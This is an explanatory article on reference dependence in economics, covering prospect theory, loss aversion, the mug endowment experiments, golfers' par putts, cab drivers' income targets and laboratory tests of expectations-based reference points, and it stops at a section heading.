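# Reference dependence: how people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point

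## From total wealth to gains and losses, 1952–1992

Reference dependence is the tendency to judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, rather than by its absolute level. Outcomes above the reference point count as gains and those below it as losses, so a salary of $60,000 pleases someone who earned $50,000 last year and disappoints someone who earned $70,000. The idea is central to behavioural economics, the part of economics that draws on psychology, and researchers have used it to explain how people gamble, invest, trade and decide how long to work. Most of them took it from prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Economists still disagree about what determines the reference point in a given case and whether an outsider can know it before seeing what people do.

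### Expected utility and two early departures

The theory that Kahneman and Tversky wanted to replace goes back to the eighteenth century. Daniel Bernoulli considered a game in which Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, then pays Paul 2ⁿ ducats if the first head comes on toss n. Every possible toss adds one ducat to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite, yet Paul would surely sell his place in the game for a modest sum. Bernoulli concluded that people care about the usefulness of money, its utility, and that an extra ducat adds less utility the more ducats one has. In the modern version, which O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, set out in detail, a person with wealth w who faces outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, values the gamble at

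p₁·u(w + x₁) + p₂·u(w + x₂) + …

This sum is the gamble's expected utility. The w inside the brackets means that people add each possible win or loss to everything else they own and compare the totals. If u flattens out as wealth grows, the person is risk-averse and prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

Expected utility theory has trouble with small bets. A utility curve that spans a person's whole wealth is almost straight over a range of $100, so someone who follows the theory should take nearly any small bet with favourable odds. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, the theory implies that they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. Many people refuse the small bet, but almost all of them would accept the large one.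 The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a lunch companion a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. The companion declined, and explained his choice in terms of gains and losses rather than total wealth, saying "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain".

Harry Markowitz had already suggested in 1952 that utility should be judged by changes in wealth. He was working on an older puzzle about why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had tried to explain it with a utility curve over total wealth that bends one way and then the other. Markowitz instead measured utility from a person's present wealth, so the curve shifts when that wealth changes. He asked how people would choose between a sure sum and a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. They took the chance when the sure sum was ten cents, but preferred the sure sum when it was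 a million dollars. The pattern reversed for losses. As O'Donoghue and Sprenger recount, he also supposed that people dislike an even bet for equal stakes because the loss would weigh more than the gain, and he allowed that a recent windfall might move the reference level away from present wealth.

The psychologist Harry Helson came to a similar idea from the study of perception. He proposed that people judge a stimulus by its distance from an "adaptation level", roughly the average of the similar stimuli they have met before. Lukewarm water feels hot to someone who has just held a hand in ice water. Helson's theory also includes a rule for calculating the adaptation level in advance from the stimuli a subject has met. Kahneman and Tversky kept the analogy with the senses. As Barberis (2012) relates in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, they pointed out that people notice changes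 in brightness, loudness and temperature more readily than absolute levels. However, they did not adopt a rule like Helson's for money.

### Same final amounts, opposite choices

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups different hypothetical problems. The first group, of 70 people, imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing. In this group, 84% took the sure 500. The second group, of 68 people, imagined receiving 2,000 pounds and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. In this group, 69% gambled.

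Yet the two groups faced the same choice. In both problems, the sure option leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal probability. Anyone who compares total wealth, as expected utility requires, must choose the same way in both. The answers make sense only if people ignored the initial payment and judged what came next as a gain in one problem and a loss in the other.

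Prospect theory builds this in by replacing utility of wealth with a value function, v, which takes a gain or loss x as its input. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the function a form that economists still use:

- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25 · |x|^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, the function shows diminishing sensitivity, so the step from 0 to 100 matters more than the step from 1,000 to 1,100, for both gains and losses. The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The ratio of the two weights is usually written λ (lambda). A person with λ = 1 weighs equal gains and losses the same, and a person with λ below 1 is gain-seeking, giving gains more weight than equal losses.

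We can apply the formula to both of the 1979 problems. A sure gain of 500 has a value of 500^0.88, or about 237. A 50% chance of 1,000 has a value of half of 1,000^0.88, or about 218. For losses, each value is multiplied by −2.25.

| | After receiving 1,000 | After receiving 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | gain 500 (total 1,500) | lose 500 (total 1,500) |
| Gamble, even chances | gain 1,000 or nothing (total 2,000 or 1,000) | lose 1,000 or nothing (total 1,000 or 2,000) |
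| Value of sure option | 237 | −534 |
| Value of gamble | 218 | −491 |
| Share who took the sure option | 84% | 31% |

The preference flips because of diminishing sensitivity. Doubling an amount multiplies its value by only 1.84, so an even chance of double the amount has about 92% of the value of the single amount for certain. That makes the gamble worse than a certain gain but better than a certain loss. Loss aversion doesn't affect the result, because 2.25 multiplies both options in the second problem and cancels out. The calculation omits the theory's other main component, decision weights, by which people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Including them would widen both margins, because Tversky and Kahneman found that all 25 of their subjects gave an even chance less than half the weight of a certainty.

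Loss aversion matters when a single gamble can bring either a gain or a loss. For Samuelson's lunch companion, the formula gives the $200 gain a value of 106 and the $100 loss a value of −129, so it predicts that he would decline the bet, as he did.

The estimates 0.88 and 2.25 have long been used, though they come from a small study. Tversky and Kahneman paid 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford a flat $25 each to choose on a computer between gambles and sure amounts over three sessions. None of the choices had real consequences. The two figures are medians across individuals, whose answers were not very consistent. When the same gamble came up again in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

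The same experiment did show directly that zero is a special point on the scale. In one question, the students compared two even-chance gambles. The first paid $50 or lost $20. The second lost $50 or paid an amount that the students chose to make the gambles equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so it took an extra $62 of possible gain to offset an extra $30 of possible loss. Another question was identical except that every fixed amount was $70 higher, which turned all the outcomes into gains. There, it took only an extra $29 in the better outcome to offset a $30 reduction in the worse one. A theory in which only total wealth matters cannot explain well why $70 should make so much difference.

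### Mugs

Loss aversion should also affect ordinary trade that involves no gambling. If giving up an object counts as a loss and getting it counts as a gain, owners should ask more for it than other people would offer. In 1980, Richard Thaler gave the name "endowment effect" to people's tendency to value an object more once it is theirs.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested the prediction with coffee mugs. In one experiment, they randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into sellers, buyers and choosers. Sellers received a mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a list of prices up to $9.25. Buyers said whether they would buy a mug at each price with their own money. Choosers said whether they would rather receive a mug or each amount in cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12,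 the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87.

Sellers and choosers face the same alternatives, since each will go home with either a mug or some money, so neither is richer than the other. The only difference is that the seller already has the mug. That was enough to more than double its value, whereas having to pay for a mug (buyers against choosers) made almost no difference. In parallel markets for tokens, which students could redeem for a fixed sum of cash and had no reason to miss, trade went almost exactly as standard theory predicts, so confusion about trading does not explain the result.

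The mug experiment is less conclusive about the reference point. The natural interpretation is that it shifted to owning a mug as soon as the student held one. But Kahneman and colleagues mention in a footnote that in informal pilots the effect seemed weaker when they gave people only a chance of getting an object, or a right to receive it later. Physical possession therefore seems to have mattered in addition to ownership. A sceptic could also argue that students who hold a mug expect to keep it, and that this expectation caused the effect. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having a mug from the effect of expecting to keep it.

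### The missing rule, and a case where par supplies one

This ambiguity affects the whole theory. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky usually took the reference point to be the status quo, meaning what a person has now. They added that people sometimes measure gains and losses from "an expectation or aspiration level that differs from the status quo", but gave no general rule for when. Barberis regards this as a main reason why economists were slow to apply prospect theory. For an investor in shares, the theory's predictions depend on how a loss is defined. It might be a fall in total wealth or in the value of one company's stock. It might also be a return below zero, below what a savings account pays, or below what the investor had hoped for, measured over a month or over a year.

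The two problems of 1979 show how much the theory's predictions depend on the choice of reference point. Suppose people had measured everything from their wealth before the initial payment. Both problems would then offer a sure gain of 1,500 or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, and the formula would give 624 for the sure option and 620 for the gamble. It would predict the sure option in both problems, which is wrong for the second group. To predict both results correctly, the theorist has to assume that people had already included the payment in their reference point, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theory. This creates a free-parameter problem, because if a researcher can choose the reference point after seeing the behaviour, the theory can fit almost any behaviour and so explains very little.

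One way round the problem is to find a setting, such as professional golf, with an obvious reference point that is fixed before anyone acts. On the PGA Tour, the main American circuit, a player's result is the total number of strokes over 72 holes, and in 2008 the average tournament paid out about $5 million. Each hole has a par, the three, four or five strokes that a professional often needs to finish it. Players earn no money for making par on a single hole, but par is printed on the scorecard and commentators mention it constantly. A putt to finish one stroke under par is called a birdie putt. If players treat par as the reference point, a missed par putt is a loss and a missed birdie putt is only a forgone gain, so a loss-averse player will take more care over the par putt.

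Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, tested this on 2,525,161 putts by 421 players in 239 tournaments between 2004 and 2009. Lasers had measured where each ball started and stopped. From the same distance, players made birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than par putts. After a round in 2007, Woods had said of par putts, "I think it's more important to make those than birdie putts."

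Most of the paper tries to rule out other explanations for the gap. A par putt is more often a player's second putt on the green, when the player has already learned something about the slope. Allowing for earlier putts by the player and the playing partner shrank the gap by between a fifth and a third. Pope and Schweitzer also allowed for each player's general skill, the particular hole on the particular day, which of 16 sections of the green the ball lay in, and the player's standing in the tournament. In the statistical model they used for these checks, the gap started at 3.6 percentage points and never fell below 2.6. They then matched 2,828 pairs of par and birdie putts that started within an inch of each other on the same hole in the same round. Players made 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts.

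Learning may explain part of the gap. Players learn from watching their approach shot land and roll, and par putts tend to follow shorter approaches, from which players can learn more. When Pope and Schweitzer kept only putts that followed a long approach, where there is little to learn, the gap fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. With so many putts, chance is still very unlikely to explain a gap of that size, but it is considerably smaller than the original estimate.

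Par does not settle everything about the reference point, even here. The gap between birdie and par putts narrowed from 3.8 points in the first round to 2.1 in the fourth. Pope and Schweitzer suggest that late in a tournament players start comparing themselves with their rivals. They may be right, but they did not measure what players were comparing themselves with, and a reference point that changes when the results do is again a free parameter. They also tested Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's 2006 proposal that recent expectations set the reference point. On an easy par-five hole, a professional may expect to need four strokes. Missing the birdie putt would then already feel like a loss, and the gap should close. Pope and Schweitzer used the whole field's average score on each hole as a stand-in for expectations and found evidence in that direction. The test was limited, though, because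 average scores varied little, from 0.30 strokes under par on the easiest fifth of holes to 0.33 over on the hardest.

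## Expectations as the reference point and the dispute over cab drivers, 1997–2021

Golfers have par as a public reference point, but most jobs have no equivalent. New York cab drivers became the main test case because they choose their own hours and their hourly earnings vary widely from day to day. Standard theory predicts that drivers will work longer on days when they earn more per hour and stop earlier on days when they earn less. One day's earnings hardly change a driver's lifetime wealth, so it makes sense to work more when the hourly pay is higher.

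Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found instead that drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when the hourly wage was higher. They used three samples of trip sheets, on which drivers recorded each fare by hand, and calculated the wage by dividing each day's earnings by the hours worked. Hours fell significantly as the wage rose in two of the samples. Among inexperienced drivers, the wage elasticity of hours (the percentage change in hours when the wage rises by 1%) averaged about −1. A driver with that elasticity works roughly 10% less when the wage is 10% higher, and so takes home about the same amount every day. Camerer and colleagues concluded that drivers aim for a daily income target. Falling short of it feels like a loss, so drivers keep working until they reach it and then have much less reason to continue. The paper offered only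 informal suggestions for the size of the target, such as twice the daily fee for leasing a cab.

The Princeton economist Henry Farber doubted both the method and the conclusion. Dividing earnings by hours can create a false negative relationship between wages and hours. If a trip sheet overstates the hours, the calculated wage comes out too low, so the day looks both longer and worse paid than it was. Camerer and colleagues had tried to correct for this by using other drivers' wages on the same day. Farber replied that whatever makes a day unusual may affect both wages and drivers' willingness to work. He also found that wages varied a good deal within each day, so drivers had no single daily wage to respond to.

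In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber looked instead at whether drivers stopped or looked for another passenger after each trip. Hours already worked predicted stopping well, but money already earned did not. Farber estimated that an extra $100 in earnings raised the chance of stopping after eight and a half hours by 1.1 percentage points, from about 14.7%. The standard error was 1.5 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

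But this test could have missed a target. As O'Donoghue and Sprenger explain, Farber's model assumed that every extra dollar raises the chance of stopping by the same amount, whereas a driver with a target should become more likely to stop only on reaching it. If drivers usually stop around the target, nearly all the trips in the data end below it, where income should not affect the chance of stopping. *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008) allowed for a jump in that chance at the target, which Farber treated as an unknown number that could vary between drivers and days. He found a jump, but his estimated targets varied widely from one day to the next, and most shifts ended before the driver reached the target, so he concluded that targets were of little use for predicting behaviour.

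### A rule for the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a way to work out the target in advance by assuming that the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen. Most experiments that seem to support the status quo as the reference point, including the mug experiment, are also consistent with this assumption. The predictions differ when people expect change. A shopkeeper who sells stock does not feel its loss, but may feel the loss of a sale that falls through. Someone who misses a concert feels worse if they had expected to go, even though they lose nothing they owned.

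In the model, a person who expected r and gets c has total utility

u(c|r) = m(c) + n(c|r)

The first term is consumption utility, the value of the outcome in itself. The second is gain-loss utility, the added pleasure or pain of landing above or below the reference point. The person works it out separately for each kind of good, such as shoes and money. A gain in consumption utility counts η (eta) times its size, and a loss counts ηλ times its size. (The full model also allows for diminishing sensitivity, which the examples below leave out.)

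With η = 1 and λ = 3, an unexpected gain worth one unit adds 2 to total utility, one for the thing itself and one for the pleasant surprise. An unexpected loss of one unit subtracts 4. Overall, losses count twice as much as gains, which is close to prospect theory's 2.25 even though λ is 3.

Expectations are often uncertain, so Kőszegi and Rabin compare the actual outcome with every outcome the person thought possible, weighted by its probability. Suppose someone expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and gets $50, and that losses count three times as much as gains. The comparison with $0 contributes a gain of 25 (half of 50), and the comparison with $100 contributes a loss of 75 (half of 50, times three). The total gain-loss utility is −50, which cancels out the consumption value of the $50.

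The reference point also changes more slowly than beliefs do. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes before it is due that it isn't coming will believe the news at once, but will still feel the missing money as a loss five minutes later.

People's expectations depend partly on their plans, and those expectations then affect what they want to do. Kőszegi and Rabin handle this circularity with the concept of a personal equilibrium. A plan is a personal equilibrium if a person who fully expects to carry it out, and so has that expectation as the reference point, would still want to follow it in every situation that might arise. A person with realistic expectations could not expect to follow a plan that fails this test. Several plans may pass, and the preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest expected utility beforehand. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent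 Risk Attitudes* (2007) added a choice-acclimating version for decisions made long before their outcomes, in which the choice itself resets the reference point.

### A pair of shoes

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with a shopper who values a pair of shoes at 1, in the same units as money. Suppose again that η = 1 and λ = 3, and that the shopper has long known the price will be 1.2, more than the shoes are worth.

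| | Expected to buy | Expected not to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of buying | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| Utility of not buying | −1.8 | 0 |

A shopper who expected to buy the shoes gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 from buying them, with no added gain or loss from surprise. Backing out would bring a gain of 1.2 in money and a loss of 3 for the shoes, a total of −1.8, so the shopper buys. For a shopper who expected not to buy, buying would add a gain of 1 for the unexpected shoes and a loss of 3.6 for the unexpected spending. The total would be −2.8, compared with 0 for not buying, so this shopper keeps the money.

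Both plans are therefore personal equilibria, as they are at any known price between 0.5 and 2. The shopper always buys below 0.5 and never buys above 2, whatever they expected. But the shopper can compare the two plans in advance. Buying at price p yields 1 − p and not buying yields 0, so the preferred plan is to buy only at prices up to 1.

When nothing is uncertain, loss aversion does not affect which plan is best. A plan that the person carries out delivers exactly what they expected, so it involves no gains or losses, and plans differ only in consumption utility. The person will also stick to the plan with the highest consumption utility, since switching would reduce that utility and bring losses as well.

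Now suppose the shopper expected an even chance that the shoes would be free and otherwise a price far too high to pay, but the actual price is somewhere in between. The shopper had not expected to spend anything in either case, so each unit of money spent now counts as 4, with 1 for the money itself and 3 for the loss. The shoes are worth 2 compared with the expectation of going home without them, because they are a gain, and 4 compared with the expectation of getting them free, because they prevent a loss. The average is 3, so the shopper pays at most 3/4, or 0.75.

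If the chance of free shoes had been 0.9, the shoes would be worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8, and the highest acceptable price would be 0.95. The more likely people thought they were to get something, the more they will pay to avoid going without it, which Kőszegi and Rabin call the attachment effect.

Expecting a lower price can also reduce what someone will pay when the actual price turns out higher. If the shopper was certain of buying the shoes at 0.4, a surprise price of up to 1.2 is acceptable, because only the extra 0.8 feels like a loss. If the shopper expected to get them for nothing, the limit falls to 1.

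### What the rule leaves open

Kőszegi and Rabin wanted to reduce the free-parameter problem by deriving the reference point from a person's circumstances, and they described their model as a step towards a "zero-degrees-of-freedom" method. But the relevant expectations are those a person held after first thinking about the decision, and the researcher still has to judge when that was. If a shopper has thought about the shoes for weeks, her expectations include the earlier uncertainty about the price, while someone who first notices them in a shop window with the price attached has no such uncertainty. If there was an even chance during those weeks that the shoes would be free, the first shopper pays at most 0.75 and the second pays up to 1, although they like the shoes equally.

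Carassus and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the existence of personal equilibria*, proved that, under certain technical conditions, an investor trading over several periods has at least one preferred personal equilibrium, so the rule gives an answer in that setting. Their proof requires a smooth gain-loss function, which excludes the sharp change in slope at zero that Kőszegi and Rabin use to represent loss aversion over small amounts. They leave open whether an investor could have several preferred equilibria, in which case the theory would not determine a single reference point.

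### Back to the drivers

Kőszegi and Rabin applied the model to a driver who works in the morning, learns what the afternoon will pay, and then decides whether to keep working. The driver has expectations about both income and effort. Suppose an afternoon's work takes effort worth $100 to the driver, who had expected the afternoon to pay either over $200 or under $50, with equal probability. With η = 1 and λ = 3, a driver whose morning went as expected will keep working for $100 or more. A driver who earned $30 less than expected in the morning will keep working for $90, because the extra work also reduces a loss.

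More generally, the more the morning's earnings exceed expectations, the more the driver must be able to earn in the afternoon to keep working. This reproduces the pattern that Camerer and colleagues reported. But if the driver expected the good morning, the target was already higher and the afternoon decision does not change. Expecting a good afternoon makes the driver willing to work longer. If the chance of a lucrative afternoon had been 80% instead of 50%, the driver whose morning went as expected would keep working for about $67, because stopping would mean falling further short of the expected income and the driver was already expecting to work.

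In an experiment, Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette raised the pay of bicycle messengers. O'Donoghue and Sprenger recount that the messengers worked more shifts but earned less per shift, and that those who were more loss-averse in a separate test cut back more within each shift. The extra shifts fit the expectations-based model, but the drop within each shift fits less well, because messengers who knew about the higher pay should have raised their targets to match.

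In *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, Crawford and Meng (2008) tested the model on Farber's own data. They assumed that drivers expect their usual income and hours for that day of the week, rather than estimating unknown targets. Average takings ranged from about $164 on Tuesdays to $198 on Fridays, so some of the variation in targets that troubled Farber was predictable. They also treated working longer than expected as a loss. When fares come quickly, a driver reaches the expected income before the expected hours, so income should determine when to stop, whereas on a slow day the driver reaches the expected hours first.

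When Crawford and Meng separated the shifts this way, they found that stopping depended strongly on income but not hours on good days, and on hours but not income on slow days. The two kinds of day were about equally common, which helps explain why the effect of income looked weak when Farber combined them. In the final version, published in 2011, they found that drivers became more likely to stop once they passed either their expected income or their expected hours.

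The income result is more informative than the hours result, because drivers may arrange to be home at a certain time and would then stop at their usual hours even without loss aversion. Crawford and Meng also had to infer expectations from past shifts, sometimes with only a few observations per driver, and they assumed that the target stays fixed throughout the shift.

### Five years of trips

By 2008 every licensed cab in New York recorded its fares electronically, which gave Farber far more data. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, which he circulated in 2014 and published in 2015, he used trip records from 2009 to 2013. Drivers tended to work more when earning opportunities improved, whether or not they could have anticipated it. Their response to unanticipated improvements matters because Kőszegi and Rabin's theory can predict shorter hours in that case. Farber also estimated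 that only about an eighth of the variation in daily wages was unanticipated, which would limit the importance of income targets even if drivers had them.

The title refers to a popular story that cabs are hard to find on wet days because drivers reach their earnings targets early. According to a summary in Decision Science News, Farber found that there are fewer cabs in the rain, but that drivers earn no more per hour and stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

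Some of his results were consistent with income targets. About a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers worked less when wages were higher. Eight and a half hours into a day shift, a driver who had earned 10% more was about 9% more likely to stop, though at night the difference was under 1%. Unlike Crawford and Meng's analysis, his did not include a jump in the probability of stopping at the driver's expected income.

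Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, asked a question that earlier studies had passed over, which was whether it matters when in the shift a driver earned the money. With a fixed daily target it should not, because a dollar from the first hour brings the driver just as close as a dollar from the eighth. They analysed 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers in 2013, comparing trips that ended at about the same point in a shift and allowing for the driver, time, place and weather. Overall, a driver who had earned 10% more, or about $26, was 3% more likely to stop after eight and a half hours. The timing made a large difference:

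| Hour in which the driver earned the extra $26 | Change in the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% |
| 2 | +0.4% |
| 3 | −0.4% |
| 4 | +1.0% |
| 5 | +3.6% |
| 6 | +4.9% |
| 7 | +7.9% |
| 8 | +10.2% |

These are proportional changes from a base of 13.2%, so the largest adds only about 1.35 percentage points. The figures for the first four hours could be due to chance.

Thakral and Tô explain the pattern with a target that moves during the shift. After each trip t, the new reference point r is a weighted average of the old one and E, the driver's latest forecast of the day's total earnings:

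rₜ = θ·rₜ₋₁ + (1 − θ)·Eₜ

If θ (theta) is 1, the target never moves and the timing of earnings is irrelevant. If θ is 0, the target adjusts immediately, a windfall never feels like a gain, and drivers behave as standard theory predicts. Thakral and Tô estimated θ at 0.84 per trip. The target adjusts by about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four. An unexpected $26 therefore leaves the driver about $16 ahead of target after an hour, but less than $3 ahead after four. They estimated that losses weigh 2.6 times as much as gains, compared with 2.0 when they assumed a fixed target.

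In the data, the influence of earnings declines gradually as time passes, which also changes Kőszegi and Rabin's idea of a lag. If the reference point were simply what the driver expected one trip or one hour earlier, only the latest earnings would matter.

A target that moves during the shift may reconcile some of the earlier results, since a study that uses a whole day's income combines recent earnings, which affect when drivers stop, with older earnings, which don't. Thakral and Tô also tested other explanations for the effect of recent earnings. High recent earnings predicted better business in the next hour, which should encourage drivers to keep working. New drivers did not react more strongly than experienced ones. Drivers who owned their cabs reacted more strongly than the rest, although they were less likely to be short of cash. To account for fatigue, Thakral and Tô isolated the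 variation in earnings that came from faster traffic nearby. The estimates became less precise, but recent earnings still had a strong effect.

Selection is harder to rule out. Suppose drivers are more tired on some days than on others, and the records do not show which days those are. Tired drivers go home early when they are earning little, so those still working after a poor hour are mostly energetic and likely to continue. Those still working after a good hour include tired drivers who are about to stop. Drivers would then be more likely to stop after high recent earnings even if nobody had an earnings target.

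The speed of adjustment is a free parameter, since Thakral and Tô estimated it from the same decisions it is meant to explain. The model does roughly reproduce the hour-by-hour pattern in the table, which they did not directly fit it to. But a speed estimated for cab drivers may not apply elsewhere. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that the reference points of unemployed people in Hungary took months to adjust after a change in benefits. Past income also explained these people's job searches better than rational expectations about the future did.

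Not knowing how quickly the reference point adjusts makes the theory harder to refute. Brandon and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments with market vendors, whose earnings also vary from day to day. An earlier version, from 2018, included unexpected cash windfalls in the morning. Thakral and Tô point out that if such a windfall has no effect on hours, the reference point may have adjusted to it before the vendors decided to go home. That is reasonable, but it means that an effect would support the theory while the lack of one would not count against it. To test the theory this way, a researcher would have to state in advance how long the windfall should affect the decision to stop working.

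None of the New York studies asked drivers what they expected to earn. Dupas and Robinson's *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply* used more direct information from 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, who reported how much cash they needed each day. Many behaved as if that amount was their earnings target. Dupas and Robinson suspect that drivers use it as a personal rule to keep themselves going in an exhausting job. Such a target depends more on the day's bills than on expected earnings, but researchers can learn it before the driver starts work.

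## Laboratory tests of expectations as reference points, 2011–2026

Researchers studying cab drivers had to infer what the drivers expected to earn. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell people the exact chance of each outcome, vary that chance at random and see whether their behaviour changes. If people judge outcomes against the status quo, changing the odds should make no difference, because everyone starts from the same position. In most of these tests, people decide either whether to swap one small object for another or how long to work on a boring task.

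### Swapping mugs for pens

The exchange design is meant to separate having an object from expecting to keep it, which the 1990 mug experiment could not do. Each participant gets a mug and learns the chance of being able to swap it for a pen. Someone with a 10% chance expects to go home with the mug, so giving it up should feel like a loss, while someone with a 90% chance can plan on leaving with the pen and should be less attached to the mug.

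Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster published an early test in 2011. They gave mugs to 45 people and flipped a coin in front of them to decide whether they would have a 10% or a 90% chance of being able to swap the mug for a pen. Of those with the low chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, against 43% of those with the high chance, as the model predicts. But an earlier version with 63 people had given the opposite result, with 38% of the low-chance group keeping the mug against 71% of the high-chance group. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, reports their explanation. Participants in the earlier version did not know that their odds were random, so those who were unlikely to get a swap may have concluded that the mug was worth less than the pen.

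That is plausible, but an effect that such a detail can reverse is probably not very strong. The sample of 45 is also so small that the 34-point difference has a margin of error of more than 25 points either way. The model implies a smaller difference for typical parameter values. If η = 1 and λ = 3, and people follow the preferred personal equilibrium (the best of the plans they would actually carry out), they should keep the mug if it is worth at least half as much to them as the pen when the chance of a swap is 10%, and at least two-thirds as much when it is 90%. The chance of a swap should therefore affect only people who value the mug between half and two-thirds as much as the pen, and they would have to make up a third of the sample to produce a 34-point difference.

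In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) ran a larger test in which nobody owned anything at the start. In their first experiment, 102 people tossed a coin that assigned them either a mug or a pen. One group had a 99% chance of receiving the assigned object and a 1% chance of choosing for themselves, and the other group had the reverse. A quiz checked that they understood the odds. People tended to choose the object the coin had assigned them, but those who had been almost certain to get it were no more likely to choose it than those who had not. A second experiment, with 434 people, also found virtually no sign that expectations alone could produce an endowment effect.

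Heffetz and List later came closer to Ericson and Fuster's procedure by telling some participants that the assigned object already belonged to them. Their sample had grown to 560 by the time they published in 2014. The coin's influence was usually a little weaker when a swap was unlikely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. That difference could be due to chance, but the data rule out an effect as large as 34 points in the predicted direction.

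Experiments that ask people to put a price on an object have also given mixed results. Ericson and Fuster asked 112 people how much they would accept for an object, and the answers supported the model. In 2016 a team led by Colin Camerer repeated this experiment with 262 people and found an effect 69% as large as the original. The p-value was 0.055, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility* (Smith, 2018) used a lottery to set people's expectations and found no effect on how much they later valued a good.

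### Counting zeros

The effort design resembles the cab driver's decision about when to go home. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2009, journal version 2011), Abeler, Falk and colleagues paid students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 ones and zeros. The students could work for up to an hour at 20 cents per correct table. Before starting, each chose one of two sealed envelopes, which they opened only after they had stopped working. One held a card entitling them to their earnings, and the other a card for a fixed payment, €3 for one group and €7 for the other.

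Each extra table raises a student's expected pay by 10 cents, because the earnings count only half the time. The size of the fixed payment doesn't change this, so standard theory predicts that the two groups will work equally hard. A theory that sets the reference point at the status quo predicts the same.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, however, students also compare what they get with what the other envelope would have paid. If the two amounts differ, there is an even chance of getting the smaller one, and for a loss-averse person the possible disappointment outweighs the possible pleasure. Each extra table narrows the gap until earnings reach the fixed payment, and widens it after that. With η = 1 and λ = 2, an extra table is worth 15 cents before that point and 5 cents beyond it. Students should therefore work more when the fixed payment is higher, and many should stop exactly when they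 reach it. Abeler and colleagues found both patterns, with 60 students in each group:

| | Fixed payment of €3 | Fixed payment of €7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings on stopping | €7.37 | €9.22 |
| Average time worked | 31.7 minutes | 38.1 minutes |
| Stopped at exactly €3 | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly €7 | 3.3% | 16.7% |

The averages also put an upper limit on the students' loss aversion. If λ were 3, an extra table would be worth nothing once a student's earnings reached the fixed payment, so nobody should have continued past that point, but many students in the €3 group did.

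The students might have stopped at €3 simply because that figure appeared so often in the instructions. To check this, Abeler and colleagues had a third group of 60 choose between two envelopes, one paying their earnings and the other their earnings plus €3. The figure appeared just as often in the instructions, but working more could no longer narrow the gap between the envelopes. Only 3.3% of this group stopped at €3.

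Ericson and Fuster raised another possibility that this check does not address. Students did not know that other people had a different fixed payment, and may have taken theirs as a hint about how much work the experimenters expected. A bonus on top of earnings gives no such hint, so this explanation also fits the finding that the bonus did not lead students to stop at €3. Heffetz adds that part of the difference between the groups came from students who earned less than €3 or more than €7, although the model predicts no difference in those ranges. When Camerer's team repeated the experiment with 318 people, the effect on earnings was 36% of the original and was not statistically significant (p = 0.160).

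Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, ran a version that largely removes the hint. As before, participants had an even chance of receiving their earnings. Otherwise they received either $0 or $14, and only the odds of these two amounts differed between groups. Since everyone knew about both amounts, neither could suggest a different target to different groups. The model predicts that effort will rise with the chance of $14. Heffetz reports the averages:

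| Overall chance of receiving $14 | Average earnings on stopping |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | $7.35 |
| 2 in 8 | $4.86 |
| 3 in 8 | $8.34 |

With about 30 people in each group, these averages are imprecise, but the fall (p = 0.04) and the rise (p = 0.006) are both unlikely to be due to chance. Standard theory fits the results no better, since it predicts three equal averages. Other groups had a single fixed payment, as in Bonn. The $7 group worked harder than the $3 group, but the $0 and $14 groups worked about as hard as the $7 group.

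The theory can fit this pattern only by giving up most of its predictions. Many levels of effort are personal equilibria in this task, and the prediction that effort will rise assumes that people choose the preferred one. If they may settle on any personal equilibrium, effort can rise, fall or stay the same as the chance of $14 increases. Their reference point then depends on which plan they adopt as well as on the odds they expect.

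### Do expectations have to sink in?

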